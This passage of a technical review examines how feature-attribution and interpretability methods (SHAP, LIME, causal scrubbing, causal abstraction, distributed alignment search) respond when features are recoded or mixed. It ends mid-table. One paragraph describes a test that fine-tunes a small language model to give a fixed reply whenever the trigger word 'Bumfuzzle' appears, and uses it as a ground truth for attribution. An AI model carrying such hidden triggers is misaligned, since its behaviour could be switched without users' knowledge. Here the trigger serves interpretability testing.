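| LIME with categories | 32.4% | 61.9% | 16.2% |
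| LIME with continuous values | 10.6% | 43.1% | 27.4% |

The first and third columns require a threshold to turn each method's scores into a set. Afchar and colleagues tuned the threshold on 100 other tasks. The gradient's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 87.8% when the task was only to pick the feature with the largest score, so much of its difficulty was in applying the threshold.

SHAP with mean replacement replaces each hidden feature with its mean. Afchar and colleagues attribute the method's poor results to the artificial inputs this creates, which lie outside the data. Re-expressing the features would change these inputs because it changes the mean.

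The result for Shapley values is a best case. The program had the exact average for every set of known features, which an analyst with real data has to estimate. The key also favors methods that measure what can be learned about the label from the known features, as these averages do. Still, the result is strong evidence that two programs using Shapley values can give very different answers, depending on how they fill in hidden features.

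### Unit tests for explanations

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) adapt an approach from software testing, where a unit test checks one small piece of behaviour. They built small networks by hand, each with one type of behaviour, such as a weighted sum, two features that cancel out, or a feature whose effect depends on another. For most of these networks, the reference answer for a feature is the change in output when the experimenter sets that feature to a baseline, usually zero. For the others, and for images and text, the reference answer only shows which inputs matter.

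Every method did well on the weighted sum, with a mean squared error of 0.005 or less. The results for interactions are harder to interpret because the key has to divide the credit between features. Suppose a credit model multiplies salary by 1 for young clients and by 3 for old ones, and codes young as 0 and old as 1. For an old client with a salary of 10, the output is 30. The key in *XAI-Units* removes salary first, which reduces the output to 0, so salary gets 30 and age gets 0. The Shapley value averages over both orders of removal and gives salary 20 and age 10. Shapley sampling had an average error of 0.073 on the hand-built interaction networks, but at least part of that error comes from dividing credit differently from the key rather than from being wrong about the model.

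In another test, Lee, Wong and colleagues want a method to give a nonzero score to a feature that matters when it is zero, such as a heart rate of zero. But their formula for the key subtracts the output with the feature set to zero, so the key is always zero when the feature is already zero. If the designer recoded the feature so that its important value was 1, the same formula could give it a nonzero key.

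For text, they fine-tuned a small language model to give one fixed reply whenever the rare word "Bumfuzzle" appeared in a prompt. They then scored how well each method placed the attribution on that word. On the version of the model that gave the reply most reliably, removing one word at a time scored 1.00, Shapley sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37 and integrated gradients 0.04. They suggest that integrated gradients does poorly because its straight line from baseline to input passes through points that don't correspond to any word.

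Tests on the hand-built networks also revealed a software problem. DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a baseline back through a network, had an error of 62.9 on a network with some irrelevant inputs. Lee, Wong and colleagues found that a popular program was applying a normalisation step in the wrong case. After they corrected it, the error was zero. This is a good use of a planted feature, because any attribution to an input that cannot affect the prediction is wrong, whether the input is written as x, x cubed or exp(x).

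### x and x cubed in the same table

So far, only one column has carried the planted feature. Suppose the table has two columns, x₁ = x and x₂ = x³. Model A returns x₂, and model B returns the cube of x₁. The rows are (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 8), and both models return the same value on each. But for the input (2, 1), A returns 1 and B returns 8.

A and B are therefore different functions of the two columns. Changing only x₂ can change A's output but never B's. If an explanation is a claim about which column the model reads, then one that names x₁ is true of B and false of A.

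Shapley values that average over matching rows can't distinguish the two models. The explanation of the row (2, 8) starts from the average output, which is 2. Learning the value in either column identifies the row and raises the expected output to 8, so the other column adds nothing. Whichever column comes first gets credit for the whole increase of 6, and each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 3. The scores are equal because each column determines the other, as in the earlier result.

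The same limitation applies to any score computed only from the model's outputs on real rows. A and B have the same outputs on those rows, so they get the same score.

Scores computed by varying the columns independently do separate them. For model A, the analyst can keep x₁ = 2 and fill in x₂ from the four rows. The outputs are −1, 0, 1 and 8, and their average is still 2, so knowing x₁ adds nothing. Keeping x₂ = 8 gives an output of 8 whatever x₁ is. For model B, the columns swap roles.

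| Method | A: score of x₁ | A: score of x₂ | B: score of x₁ | B: score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over matching rows | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vary columns independently | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Researchers disagree about which of these methods to prefer. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that varying features independently can show whether a model depends on a person's body mass index or their weight, which helps with debugging. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) favours this approach for loan applicants who want to know which features directly raise their chance of a loan, although Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what such scores can tell them about small changes.

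By contrast, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly averages over matching inputs. It cites the argument that the resulting scores reflect the information a feature carries, not its place in the formula. By that standard, scores of 3 and 3 are correct for both models, since x₁ and x₂ carry the same information. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends independent variation for explaining a model and matching inputs for exploring relationships in the data.

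### The objection that such inputs cannot occur

Varying x₁ and x₂ independently separates A from B only by running them on inputs such as (2, 1). The two columns can be combined in 16 ways, but 12 of these never occur because x₂ is always the cube of x₁. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* gives a more familiar example, a person under 16 with a driving licence. A model's output on inputs it will never receive may seem irrelevant.

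In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) show how much these inputs can affect an explanation. They built a loan model with two features, age and life stage, where age determines life stage. For every real applicant, the model's output depends only on whether age is above 50. When age and life stage contradict each other, the model adds an amount that depends on life stage.

Contradictory feature combinations made up 31.8% of those that Kernel SHAP evaluated. As the researchers increased the added amount, Kernel SHAP ranked life stage above age more often, although nothing changed for any real applicant. Their own method fills in hidden features only with values that the data rules allow, and it always ranked age first.

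The objection is convincing for an applicant, because someone who is 35 and middle-aged has no reason to care what the model would do with a 35-year-old in the oldest group. The objection is less convincing for an engineer, because the formula does use the life-stage column, and Kernel SHAP detected this.

Restricting the inputs also can't distinguish A from B. In the loan example, age determines life stage but not the other way round, so the two columns carry different amounts of information. With x and x cubed, each column determines the other, so the method in *RelShap* would give both columns a score of 3 in both models.

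Whether an input can occur also depends on the software around the model. Suppose a separate program calculates x₂, and a bug makes it send 1 instead of 8. The model then receives (2, 1), so model A returns the wrong answer and model B is unaffected. An engineer who wants to delete one of the columns needs to know this too, even if every row so far has been consistent.

Training only rewards correct outputs on real rows, so besides A or B it could produce model C, which reads both columns and returns the average of x₂ and the cube of x₁. For the input (2, 1), C returns 4.5. Independent variation gives each column a score of 3, and these equal scores reflect how C reads its columns. Averaging over matching rows also gives 3 and 3, but it gives those scores for A and B too, so they are no evidence that a model reads both columns.

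*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice between the two methods a catch-22. Averaging over matching inputs requires a model of how the features are related, while varying the features independently relies on unrealistic inputs. But for A and B, the experimenter can avoid the choice by running the model on (2, 1) and looking at the output.

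### A marking rule

If only one column carries the planted feature, the experimenter should accept an explanation in terms of any invertible function of that feature. For a model built to return x cubed, an explanation in terms of x or exp(x) is therefore correct. An explanation in terms of x squared is wrong if x can be negative.

If several columns carry the feature, the mark depends on the claim. For model A, the marks would be as follows.

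| The explanation names | Claim about the information the model uses | Claim about the column it reads |
|---|---|---|
| x₂, which holds x cubed | Correct | Correct |
| x₁, which holds x | Correct | Wrong |
| exp(x) | Correct | Wrong, as the table has no such column |
| x squared | Wrong | Wrong, as the table has no such column |

Checking a claim about which column a model uses requires an answer key that comes from the model. The method of Zhou and colleagues can force a model to use the information in x, but it can't force the model to use x₁ instead of x₂, because both columns predict any label equally well. The experimenter has to set the weights by hand, as in *AttributionLab*, or test the trained model on inputs that break the link between the columns.

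If an explanation gives scores as well as feature names, the experimenter can check the scores against the features' true contributions, provided that both are calculated with the same baseline and the same way of dividing interactions. Gradients are a fair answer key only if the explanation also reports a slope, for the same column and in the same unit.

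## Age in years and age in bands: recoding that loses information

Some recodings merge values, as x squared merges −1 and 1. Analysts often do this on purpose, for example by replacing age with an age band, so that 31 and 39 both become "30–39". Banding can change attribution scores a lot while changing few predictions. This does not contradict the proof that Shapley values stay the same under invertible recodings, because a person's exact age cannot be recovered from the band.

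### Years, months and bands

Suppose a model returns two points for each year of age. The table lists four people's ages in years, in months and as the midpoint of a ten-year band. The scores are Shapley values computed with these four people as the background rows. Since the model has only one feature, each score is the output minus the average output.

| Age in years | Age in months | Band midpoint | Output from years or months | Output from midpoint | Score from years or months | Score from midpoint |
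|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 372 | 35 | 62 | 70 | −16 | −10 |
| 39 | 468 | 35 | 78 | 70 | 0 | −10 |
| 42 | 504 | 45 | 84 | 90 | 6 | 10 |
| 44 | 528 | 45 | 88 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

Converting age from years to months loses no information. Dividing by 12 recovers the years, so an adjusted model can do that division first and return the same outputs as before. Converting months to whole years can lose information, because someone who is 377 months old is 31 years and 5 months old, and the table would keep only the 31.

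No adjusted model can recover the old outputs from the bands. Any formula that receives 35 for both of the first two people must give them the same output, but the old outputs were 62 and 78. The best compromise is 70, which is off by 8 for each. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer research, warns that grouping a continuous measurement loses information, and that the loss is greatest with two groups.

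Banding does no harm if the model already treats every age in a band alike. A decision tree that compares age only with 30 and 40 treats 31 and 39 the same. The thresholds in a model's trees divide the inputs into a grid. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, prove that Shapley values that fill in hidden features from a background distribution are the same for everyone in a cell of that grid. Bands that match the grid therefore leave these scores unchanged. Scores that average over matching rows can still change, because an exact age may reveal more about a person's other features than a band does.

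Bands are also a practical problem for SHAP and LIME, which have to run the model on artificial rows. If those rows contain bands, someone has to turn "30–39" back into an age. In *Latent SHAP*, Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022) point out that both methods need an invertible map for this, and that maps which aggregate values have no inverse. They instead estimate the model's output for such a row by taking a weighted average of its outputs on similar rows. Using the midpoint is simpler, but it explains the model's behaviour at 35, an age nobody in the table has.

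### One categorical column split into several

One-hot encoding splits a category such as occupation into yes-or-no columns. *LIMEtree* (2020) notes that the category can be recovered exactly from these columns, whereas a number cannot be recovered exactly from its band. The encoding can still change Shapley values, because it adds features.

Suppose a model awards a bonus of 12 to nurses who work nights and nothing to anyone else. Nurses, cooks and drivers are equally common, and half of each group work nights. The average bonus is 2, so the scores for a nurse on nights must add up to 12 − 2 = 10. If occupation is one column, it scores 6 and night work scores 4.

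With three yes-or-no columns for occupation, night work scores 4.5 and the three columns add up to 5.5. Learning that someone works nights raises the expected bonus by 2 if their occupation is unknown, and by 6 if they are known to be a nurse. A single occupation column comes before night work in half of the orders, but at least one of the three columns comes before it in three quarters of them, so night work gets more credit.

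Amoukou and colleagues recommend revealing the three columns together, which restores the scores of 6 and 4. In their test with one categorical and three numerical features, the sum of the separate columns' scores often had the opposite sign from the correct score. Filom and colleagues show that adding up the columns' scores also fails when the values of hidden features come from a background distribution, and call the practice a "common misconception". Their remedy is the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value that keeps the columns of a group next to each other in every order. The columns' Owen values add up to the score of the original column.

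### Recoding age and race in census data

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested recodings that an analyst might choose for ordinary reasons. They used gradient-boosted trees on two data sets from Virginia in 2018. They used the first, with 46,144 people and 8 features, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They used the second, with 25,524 people and 16 features, to predict whether a person had public health insurance.

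They grouped ages into bands of equal width or with equal numbers of people. For race, they separated one category from the rest or merged the categories into two or three groups. They encoded every categorical feature as yes-or-no columns and added up the scores of the race columns.

In one set of experiments, a new model was trained for each recoding. Age tended to be less important when there were fewer bands, which makes sense because with a single band everyone would have the same value and age would score zero. With 5 or 10 bands on the income data, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking for some people. The data has only 8 features, so the ranking must have counted yes-or-no columns separately. When age had been the most important feature, it often dropped by 3 to 5 places.

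Separating one race from the rest lowered the average importance of race in every version. When White was the separate category, the average fell only slightly, but far fewer people had race as their most important feature.

These results combine the effects of recoding and retraining. In other experiments, Hwang and colleagues trained the model on the original data and then changed only the inputs to the explanation. For one person, they divided age into 12 bands of equal width and replaced each age with the median age in its band. The score for age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and its rank fell from first to fifth.

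They explain this kind of drop with an invented loan applicant, Ann, who is 30. The other three people in the data table are 40, 40 and 50, so her age stands out. If the ages are recoded as "below 50" and "50 and above", she shares a band with two of the others, and her age no longer stands out.

### Hiding a feature's importance

A company could use this effect to make a protected feature look unimportant. Hwang and colleagues imagine an auditor who can run the model and SHAP but receives only data the company has already processed. The company searches for the age bands that push age furthest down SHAP's importance ranking.

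To test this, they ran 300 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses earlier results to choose what to try next. They required the explanations to fit the model at least as well as they did with bands of equal width. They measured this fit, called fidelity, as the share of people whose scores still added up to the class the model had predicted.

The search pushed age below its original rank on both data sets, and usually below its rank with equal-width bands. Fidelity ranged from 88.6% to 97.4%, depending on the data and the number of bands. On the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one group brought the importance of race close to zero, with a fidelity of 98%.

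The attack is plausible, but a fidelity of 88.6% means that more than one explanation in ten pointed to the wrong class. Fidelity also misses changes in the predicted probability that don't change the class. It is also unclear whether the model was held fixed. Hwang and colleagues describe it as trained on the original ages in their account of the experiments, but on recoded ages in their formal definition of the attack. If the definition is right, retraining caused part of the effect.

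SHAP's own randomness can also change rankings when nobody recodes anything. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions of the same models repeatedly, each time with a new sample of 100 background rows. For a neural network on the Virginia income data, the top three features differed between runs by more than a reference level in 24% of comparisons. They based the reference level on rankings shuffled at random to a limited degree. The 2025 experiments used a different type of model and reported no such comparison, so it is hard to say how many of the smaller rank changes were noise.

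### SHAP and LIME on the same people

Patel measured this kind of noise while replacing ages with band midpoints in the input to a fixed model. The model was a random forest of 200 trees with 12 features, each in a single column. Patel trained it to predict income from another set of American census data, using exact ages. The replacement ages came from 3, 5 or 10 bands, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 was assigned an age of 29.2.

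Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people under each recoding, running SHAP three times and LIME five times. Patel switched off LIME's own binning because it would have put the original ages into bands as well. To estimate the noise, Patel reran each method on the original ages with different random numbers and recorded how much the score for age changed.

In the table, a ratio above 1 means that banding typically moved the score for age by more than a rerun did.

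| Age bands | People whose predicted class changed | SHAP: change relative to noise | LIME: change relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 5.8% | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 1.7% | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 0.8% | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 1.7% | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| 5, equal numbers | 3.3% | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.8% | 2.4 | 0.1 |

SHAP's scores changed by more than the noise in all six cases, but LIME's did so only in the two cases with three bands. Banding may still have affected LIME's scores in the other four. Patel used the same random numbers before and after banding, but different ones to measure the noise, so a real effect can be smaller than the difference between two ordinary runs.

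SHAP and LIME scores have different units, so Patel compared them as shares of the total attribution. Recoding age into bands changed its share 3.0 to 14.1 times as much in SHAP as in LIME. With three bands of equal width, for instance, age's share typically moved by 5.2 percentage points in SHAP and 1.2 in LIME.

Patel cautions that part of this difference may follow from how SHAP defines its scores. SHAP scores must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so when banding changes a prediction relative to the average, at least one score has to change. A LIME score is the slope of a fitted line, and the line can move up or down without changing its slope. Consistent with this, people whose predictions changed more tended to have larger changes in their SHAP score for age, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76, compared with about 0.10 for LIME. LIME also fits its line across several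 bands, which may smooth out the steps between them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it isn't good evidence that LIME is more reliable.

Banding age hardly changed the order of the features. In all six cases, the typical correlation between the rankings before and after banding was at least 0.979, and the typical person's top three features stayed the same. Banding could still change what a reader concludes from the size of the score for age, but a reader who looks only at the top three features would usually not notice.

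The 2025 experiments found shifts of up to 20 places, but those were the largest among thousands of people, in rankings with many more columns and after retraining, whereas Patel reports what happened to a typical person. Patel also found that with three bands of equal width, age itself moved by at least one place in SHAP's rankings for 80% of people. Both studies used American income data and tree-based models, so neither shows how large the effect would be with other data or models.

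### Which condition each recoding breaks

The invariance theorem for Shapley values requires that each feature keeps its information, that the model undoes the recoding before using the feature, and that the list of features stays the same. Every recoding above that changed the scores breaks at least one of these conditions.

| Recoding | What changes |
|---|---|
| Years to months, with division by 12 added to the model | Nothing that affects the scores |
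| Years to months, with the model left as it was | The input to a fixed model |
| Ages to band midpoints, with the model left as it was | Information is lost, and the input to a fixed model changes |
| Ages to bands, with a new model | Information is lost, and the model changes |
| Occupation split into yes-or-no columns | The list of features |
| Race categories merged, then split into fewer columns | Information is lost, and the list of features changes |

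Patel proves that, for a fixed model, adding a banding step gives the same SHAP scores as explaining the original model with the person's age and the background rows' ages already banded. This is because banding changes only the age column, so the ages can be banded before or after SHAP fills in hidden features from the background rows. Patel checked this for 12 people, and the two sets of scores were identical. Banding therefore changes SHAP's scores only by changing the ages at which the model is evaluated.

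The new scores are misleading if the bank's model receives exact ages, because a score of −10 for the 39-year-old in the first table then describes a calculation that the bank never makes. If the bank instead puts ages into bands before every decision, −10 is the right score and 0 is misleading.

### A short check for an auditor

An auditor who receives a recoded table can first try to rebuild the old column from the new one. This requires the original data, which the auditor in the 2025 scenario never sees, so the auditor should ask for it. If two people with different ages have the same value in the new column, the recoding has lost information. If a category was split into yes-or-no columns, each row should lead back to exactly one original category.

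Next, the auditor should run the old and new versions of the model on every row and compare their numerical outputs, not just the predicted classes. With ten bands, only one of Patel's 120 people changed class, but about half had an unusually large change in their SHAP score for age. The auditor should also compare outputs on some of the artificial rows that SHAP creates, because two models can agree on all real rows and still differ on those.

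The auditor also needs to know whether the background data went through the same recoding as the person's age. In the example with four people, the 31-year-old scores −10 if all the ages are in bands. If only that person's age is in a band, the score is −8, because the average still comes from the exact ages. The error is much larger with months. If the adjusted model receives the person's age as 372 months but the background ages in years, the score is 55.5 instead of −16.

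If the recoding passes all three checks and the number of columns is the same, the exact Shapley values must match. Any remaining difference comes from estimation, and rerunning SHAP on the old table shows how large such differences usually are. If the number of columns has changed, the auditor should first group the columns that came from one feature. LIME scores may still differ, since LIME can give different results for x and x cubed.

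## Features inside a neural network

A data table has column names, so an auditor can see whether a model receives age in years or in months. A neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, have no such labels, so researchers have to work out what they represent. One researcher may say that an activation represents x, while another says it represents x cubed.

Anyone with access to the network can check whether an activation equals x cubed by reading its values, which would be −1, 0, 1 and 8 when x is −1, 0, 1 and 2. But researchers usually use "represents" more loosely, to mean that an activation carries the information in a feature and that later layers use that information. In this sense, an activation equal to x cubed also represents x and exp(x). An experiment can distinguish the claims that the activation represents x, x cubed or exp(x) only if it takes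 the activation's numerical value into account.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Causal scrubbing doesn't use that value. Its hypotheses each consist of a diagram of simple calculation steps and a list that matches each step to a part of the network. The list doesn't include a formula for converting a step's value into an activation.

In an example from Redwood Research, a network takes three numbers as input. According to the hypothesis, part A of the network checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D checks whether either answer was yes. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other without harming performance. Parts that don't appear in the hypothesis can take their activations from any input.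 The program works back from the output to the input, making all these replacements together and choosing at random among the permitted ones.

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish hypotheses that name x, x cubed and exp(x), because all three permit the same replacements, as in the earlier example with four inputs.

The method is much better at detecting a wrong account of where information travels. Redwood Research studied a small language model that predicts repeated text by using what followed a word earlier in the passage. The initial hypothesis about how the model does this recovered only 35% of its performance. A revised hypothesis that included several more routes through the network recovered 86%.

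A high score can still be misleading. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a model that receives two bits and should return 1 when they differ, but instead returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. The false hypothesis that it returns the second bit allows the program to swap the first bit freely. The swaps correct as many answers as they spoil, so the average error stays at one half and the hypothesis passes. Comparing the outputs input by input would reveal the mistake. In a comment on that work, one of the developers of causal scrubbing regrets having presented the method as a test of hypotheses. The developer now prefers to say that it computes a strong prediction from a hypothesis, and a false hypothesis can lead to a true prediction.

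### Predicting the activation's value

In an appendix, Redwood Research describes a variant that does use the activation's value. The analyst writes a formula that predicts the activation from the input. The program keeps this prediction but replaces the residual, the part of the activation that the prediction missed, with the residual from a random input. If the formula captures everything important, performance should not suffer.

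Suppose a neuron holds x³ for the four usual values of x, and the network returns that number. The table shows the results for three predictions.

| Predicted activation | Residuals at x = −1, 0, 1, 2 | Average squared error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 13.5 |
| x cubed | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| exp(x) | −1.37, −1, −1.72, 0.61 | 1.59 |

In the first row, the prediction for the input x = 1 is 1. If the program draws the residual 6 from the input x = 2, the network returns 7 instead of 1.

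This variant can therefore tell x from x cubed, but only as predictions of a number. The explanations "the feature is x, and the neuron stores its cube" and "the feature is x cubed, and the neuron stores it directly" predict the same activations, so both have an error of zero. Researchers learn which number this neuron holds, which they could not have learned from the network's outputs alone. Another neuron in the same network may hold x.

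The result also depends on scale. If the neuron held 2x³, the prediction x³ would leave a residual of x³ and an average squared error of 25. If it held x³ + 5, there would be no error, because a residual of 5 is the same for every input.

In a small network that checks whether parentheses balance, Redwood Research predicted part of one attention head's output from the share of parentheses that were opening ones. Hypotheses that included this prediction recovered 88% or 72% of the network's performance, depending on their other assumptions. An analyst could replace the share with its cube and take the cube root in the formula without changing either figure.

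### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing mostly checks that replacements do not change performance. Causal abstraction, a related framework, also requires replacements to change the network's output to match the algorithm's. In this framework, a network implements an algorithm if changing a step of the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network always lead to the same output.

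*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one pair matches. A simple algorithm stores whether each pair matches as an intermediate result, then compares the two results.

The standard experiment, an interchange intervention, uses two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. Suppose the source is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, whose first pair doesn't match. The experimenter runs the algorithm on the base but takes the result for the first pair from the source. Now neither pair counts as matching, so the algorithm returns True. The experimenter then runs the network on the base, replaces the activations of the corresponding neurons with those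 from the source, and checks whether the network also returns True. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such experiments in which the algorithm and the network agree.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to run this algorithm, and the two agreed in every case. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter only copies activations from one run to another, without having to specify which number stands for "match", so this method can't distinguish x from exp(x) either.

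### Translating a network's variables

Geiger and colleagues also prove a general theorem about changes of variable. They treat a network as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. A bijective translation τ converts all the variables together into new ones. The new rules convert back, apply the old rules and convert forward again:

F*(v*) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v*))).

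This is the composition argument applied to every variable in the network. By the theorem, fixing new variables gives the same result as making a matching change to the old model and then translating. So a translation preserves the model's behaviour under intervention as well as its ordinary outputs.

One example is a model that receives two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. Its middle layer stores the bits rotated by 20 degrees.

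| Bits | Stored numbers | Stored numbers after translation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94, −0.34 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.34, 0.94 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28, 0.60 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Rotating the two stored numbers back recovers both bits, although neither number is a bit. For the input (0, 1), setting the first translated variable to 1 requires changing both stored numbers, from 0.34 and 0.94 to 1.28 and 0.60. The theorem covers this case because it allows a change to one translated variable to correspond to changes in several old variables.

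For the same reason, the theorem doesn't show where a network stores anything. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under intervention doesn't determine where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables.

### Relabelling one variable and mixing several

If τ only converts one neuron's value from h to exp(h), it is harmless because the other neurons' values stay the same, but a τ that mixes several neurons can change whether the output depends on a variable at all.

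*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two small circuits. Both take two pairs of bits and return 1 if both pairs match or neither does. The first circuit stores B1 and B2, which record whether each pair matches, and compares them. The second stores D1, which is the same as B1, and D2, the final answer computed directly from the four bits, and returns D2.

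| First pair matches | Second pair matches | B1, B2 | D1, D2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| No | No | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

Each pair of stored values determines the other, so the map between the pairs is a bijection, and one circuit is a translation of the other. Yet changing B1 alone always changes the output, while changing D1 alone never does. These results are consistent because changing B1 while B2 stays fixed means changing both D1 and D2.

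The test for dependence keeps everything else fixed. Relabelling B1's values as 5 and 9 doesn't change what is held fixed, but replacing B2 with D2 does.

The same can happen in a data table. If the columns are x and w, a model that returns w doesn't depend on x. If an analyst replaces w with s = x + w, the same model becomes s − x, which depends on x. Replacing x with x cubed or exp(x) doesn't cause this problem because the new column is computed from x alone.

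### Maps that fit any algorithm to any network

Researchers who look for an algorithm inside a trained network rarely expect each step to have its own neurons, so they use an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new variables. They convert the activations, swap the variables that correspond to one step of the algorithm, convert everything back and let the network finish running. Distributed alignment search trains the map to make the network's outputs after these swaps match the algorithm's.

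*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions. First, the possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images. Second, different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Third, for each possible output, every layer has some setting of its activations that produces it. Fourth, the network's neurons can match the order of the algorithm's steps. Fifth, the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for common networks but acknowledge that the second and third sometimes fail.

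In an invented example of such a map, a network reports whether a number from 0 to 3 is greater than 1. An absurd algorithm for this task first stores whether the number is odd or even. It then returns the right answer if the stored result is correct and the wrong answer otherwise. On ordinary runs the stored result is always correct, so the algorithm and the network agree.

If the base is 3 and the source is 2, copying "even" from the source makes the stored result wrong for 3, so the algorithm returns "no". To make the network do the same, an analyst can choose a map that converts the activations for 3 into the pair (odd, 3) and those for 2 into (even, 2). The swap then creates the pair (even, 3), which no input produces, so the analyst can convert it back into any unused activations that make the network answer "no". The pairs (even, 1), (odd, 0) and (odd, 2) work the same way. With these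 four entries, the network matches the algorithm in every interchange intervention, even if the map, rather than the network, calculates whether a number is odd.

### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested how easily a program can learn such maps. One set of experiments used the matching-pairs task, with lists of numbers instead of shapes. The trained networks had three layers and solved the task almost perfectly.

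With linear maps, which only take weighted sums of the activations, accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer, which could suggest that the network keeps the two intermediate results in its earlier layers. With more flexible, non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so that evidence disappeared. The most flexible map also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

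The other experiments used the Pythia language models and a task called indirect object identification. A sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm stores which of the two names comes first when the sentence repeats them and uses this to choose the answer.

Only the two larger of the four model sizes learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four, and reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A perfect score from such a map is therefore not evidence that the model runs the algorithm.

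Training still reduced how complex the map had to be. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was almost perfect from the start, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own and came close to 100% at the end. The results for simple maps, unlike those for the eight-layer map, show that something in the trained model made the algorithm easier to find.

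### Counting explanations of a small network

The maps in these experiments can be very elaborate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether simpler methods leave a single explanation, using networks small enough to search almost completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1.

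Two candidate algorithms were tried. One returns 1 if at least one bit is 1 and at least one is 0. The other checks separately for each of the two inputs that should give 1.

| Bits A, B | At least one is 1 | At least one is 0 | Only B is 1 | Only A is 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

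These algorithms are not relabellings of each other, because the two middle rows have the same intermediate results only in the first algorithm, and the top and bottom rows only in the second. Even so, Méloux and colleagues found perfect matches for both algorithms in the same network, 159 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, first looking for circuits, or parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and finding 85. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 altogether. They did not count the harmless swap of a neuron's labels 0 and 1 as a new reading, so the total consists mostly of explanations that disagree about the algorithm or its location.

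Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from 2 to 5, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, but they did not clearly fall further after four.

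These are toy networks, and nobody can list all the explanations of a large language model. But Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Researchers who believe the problem disappears in large models would need to explain why.

### Linear maps

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues then no longer applies, and linear maps did not make small untrained models look as if they ran the algorithm. But networks may store some features non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found such features. Geiger and colleagues also object to building linearity into the theory. They would let researchers try any division of a network into separate features and test by experiment which divisions are useful.

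The restriction also fails to separate harmless changes from damaging ones. It forbids replacing one neuron's value h with exp(h), which would not affect any interchange intervention, but allows a map to mix every neuron in a layer.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show how linear mixing can go wrong. They imagine a language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no connection to later layers, so it can't affect the output.

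In an invented example, n is −0.5 for a singular subject and 0.5 for a plural one, and the model outputs "are" whenever n is positive. The extra neuron g is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". A linear map can replace n and g with their sum and difference.

| | n | g | Sum | Difference | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
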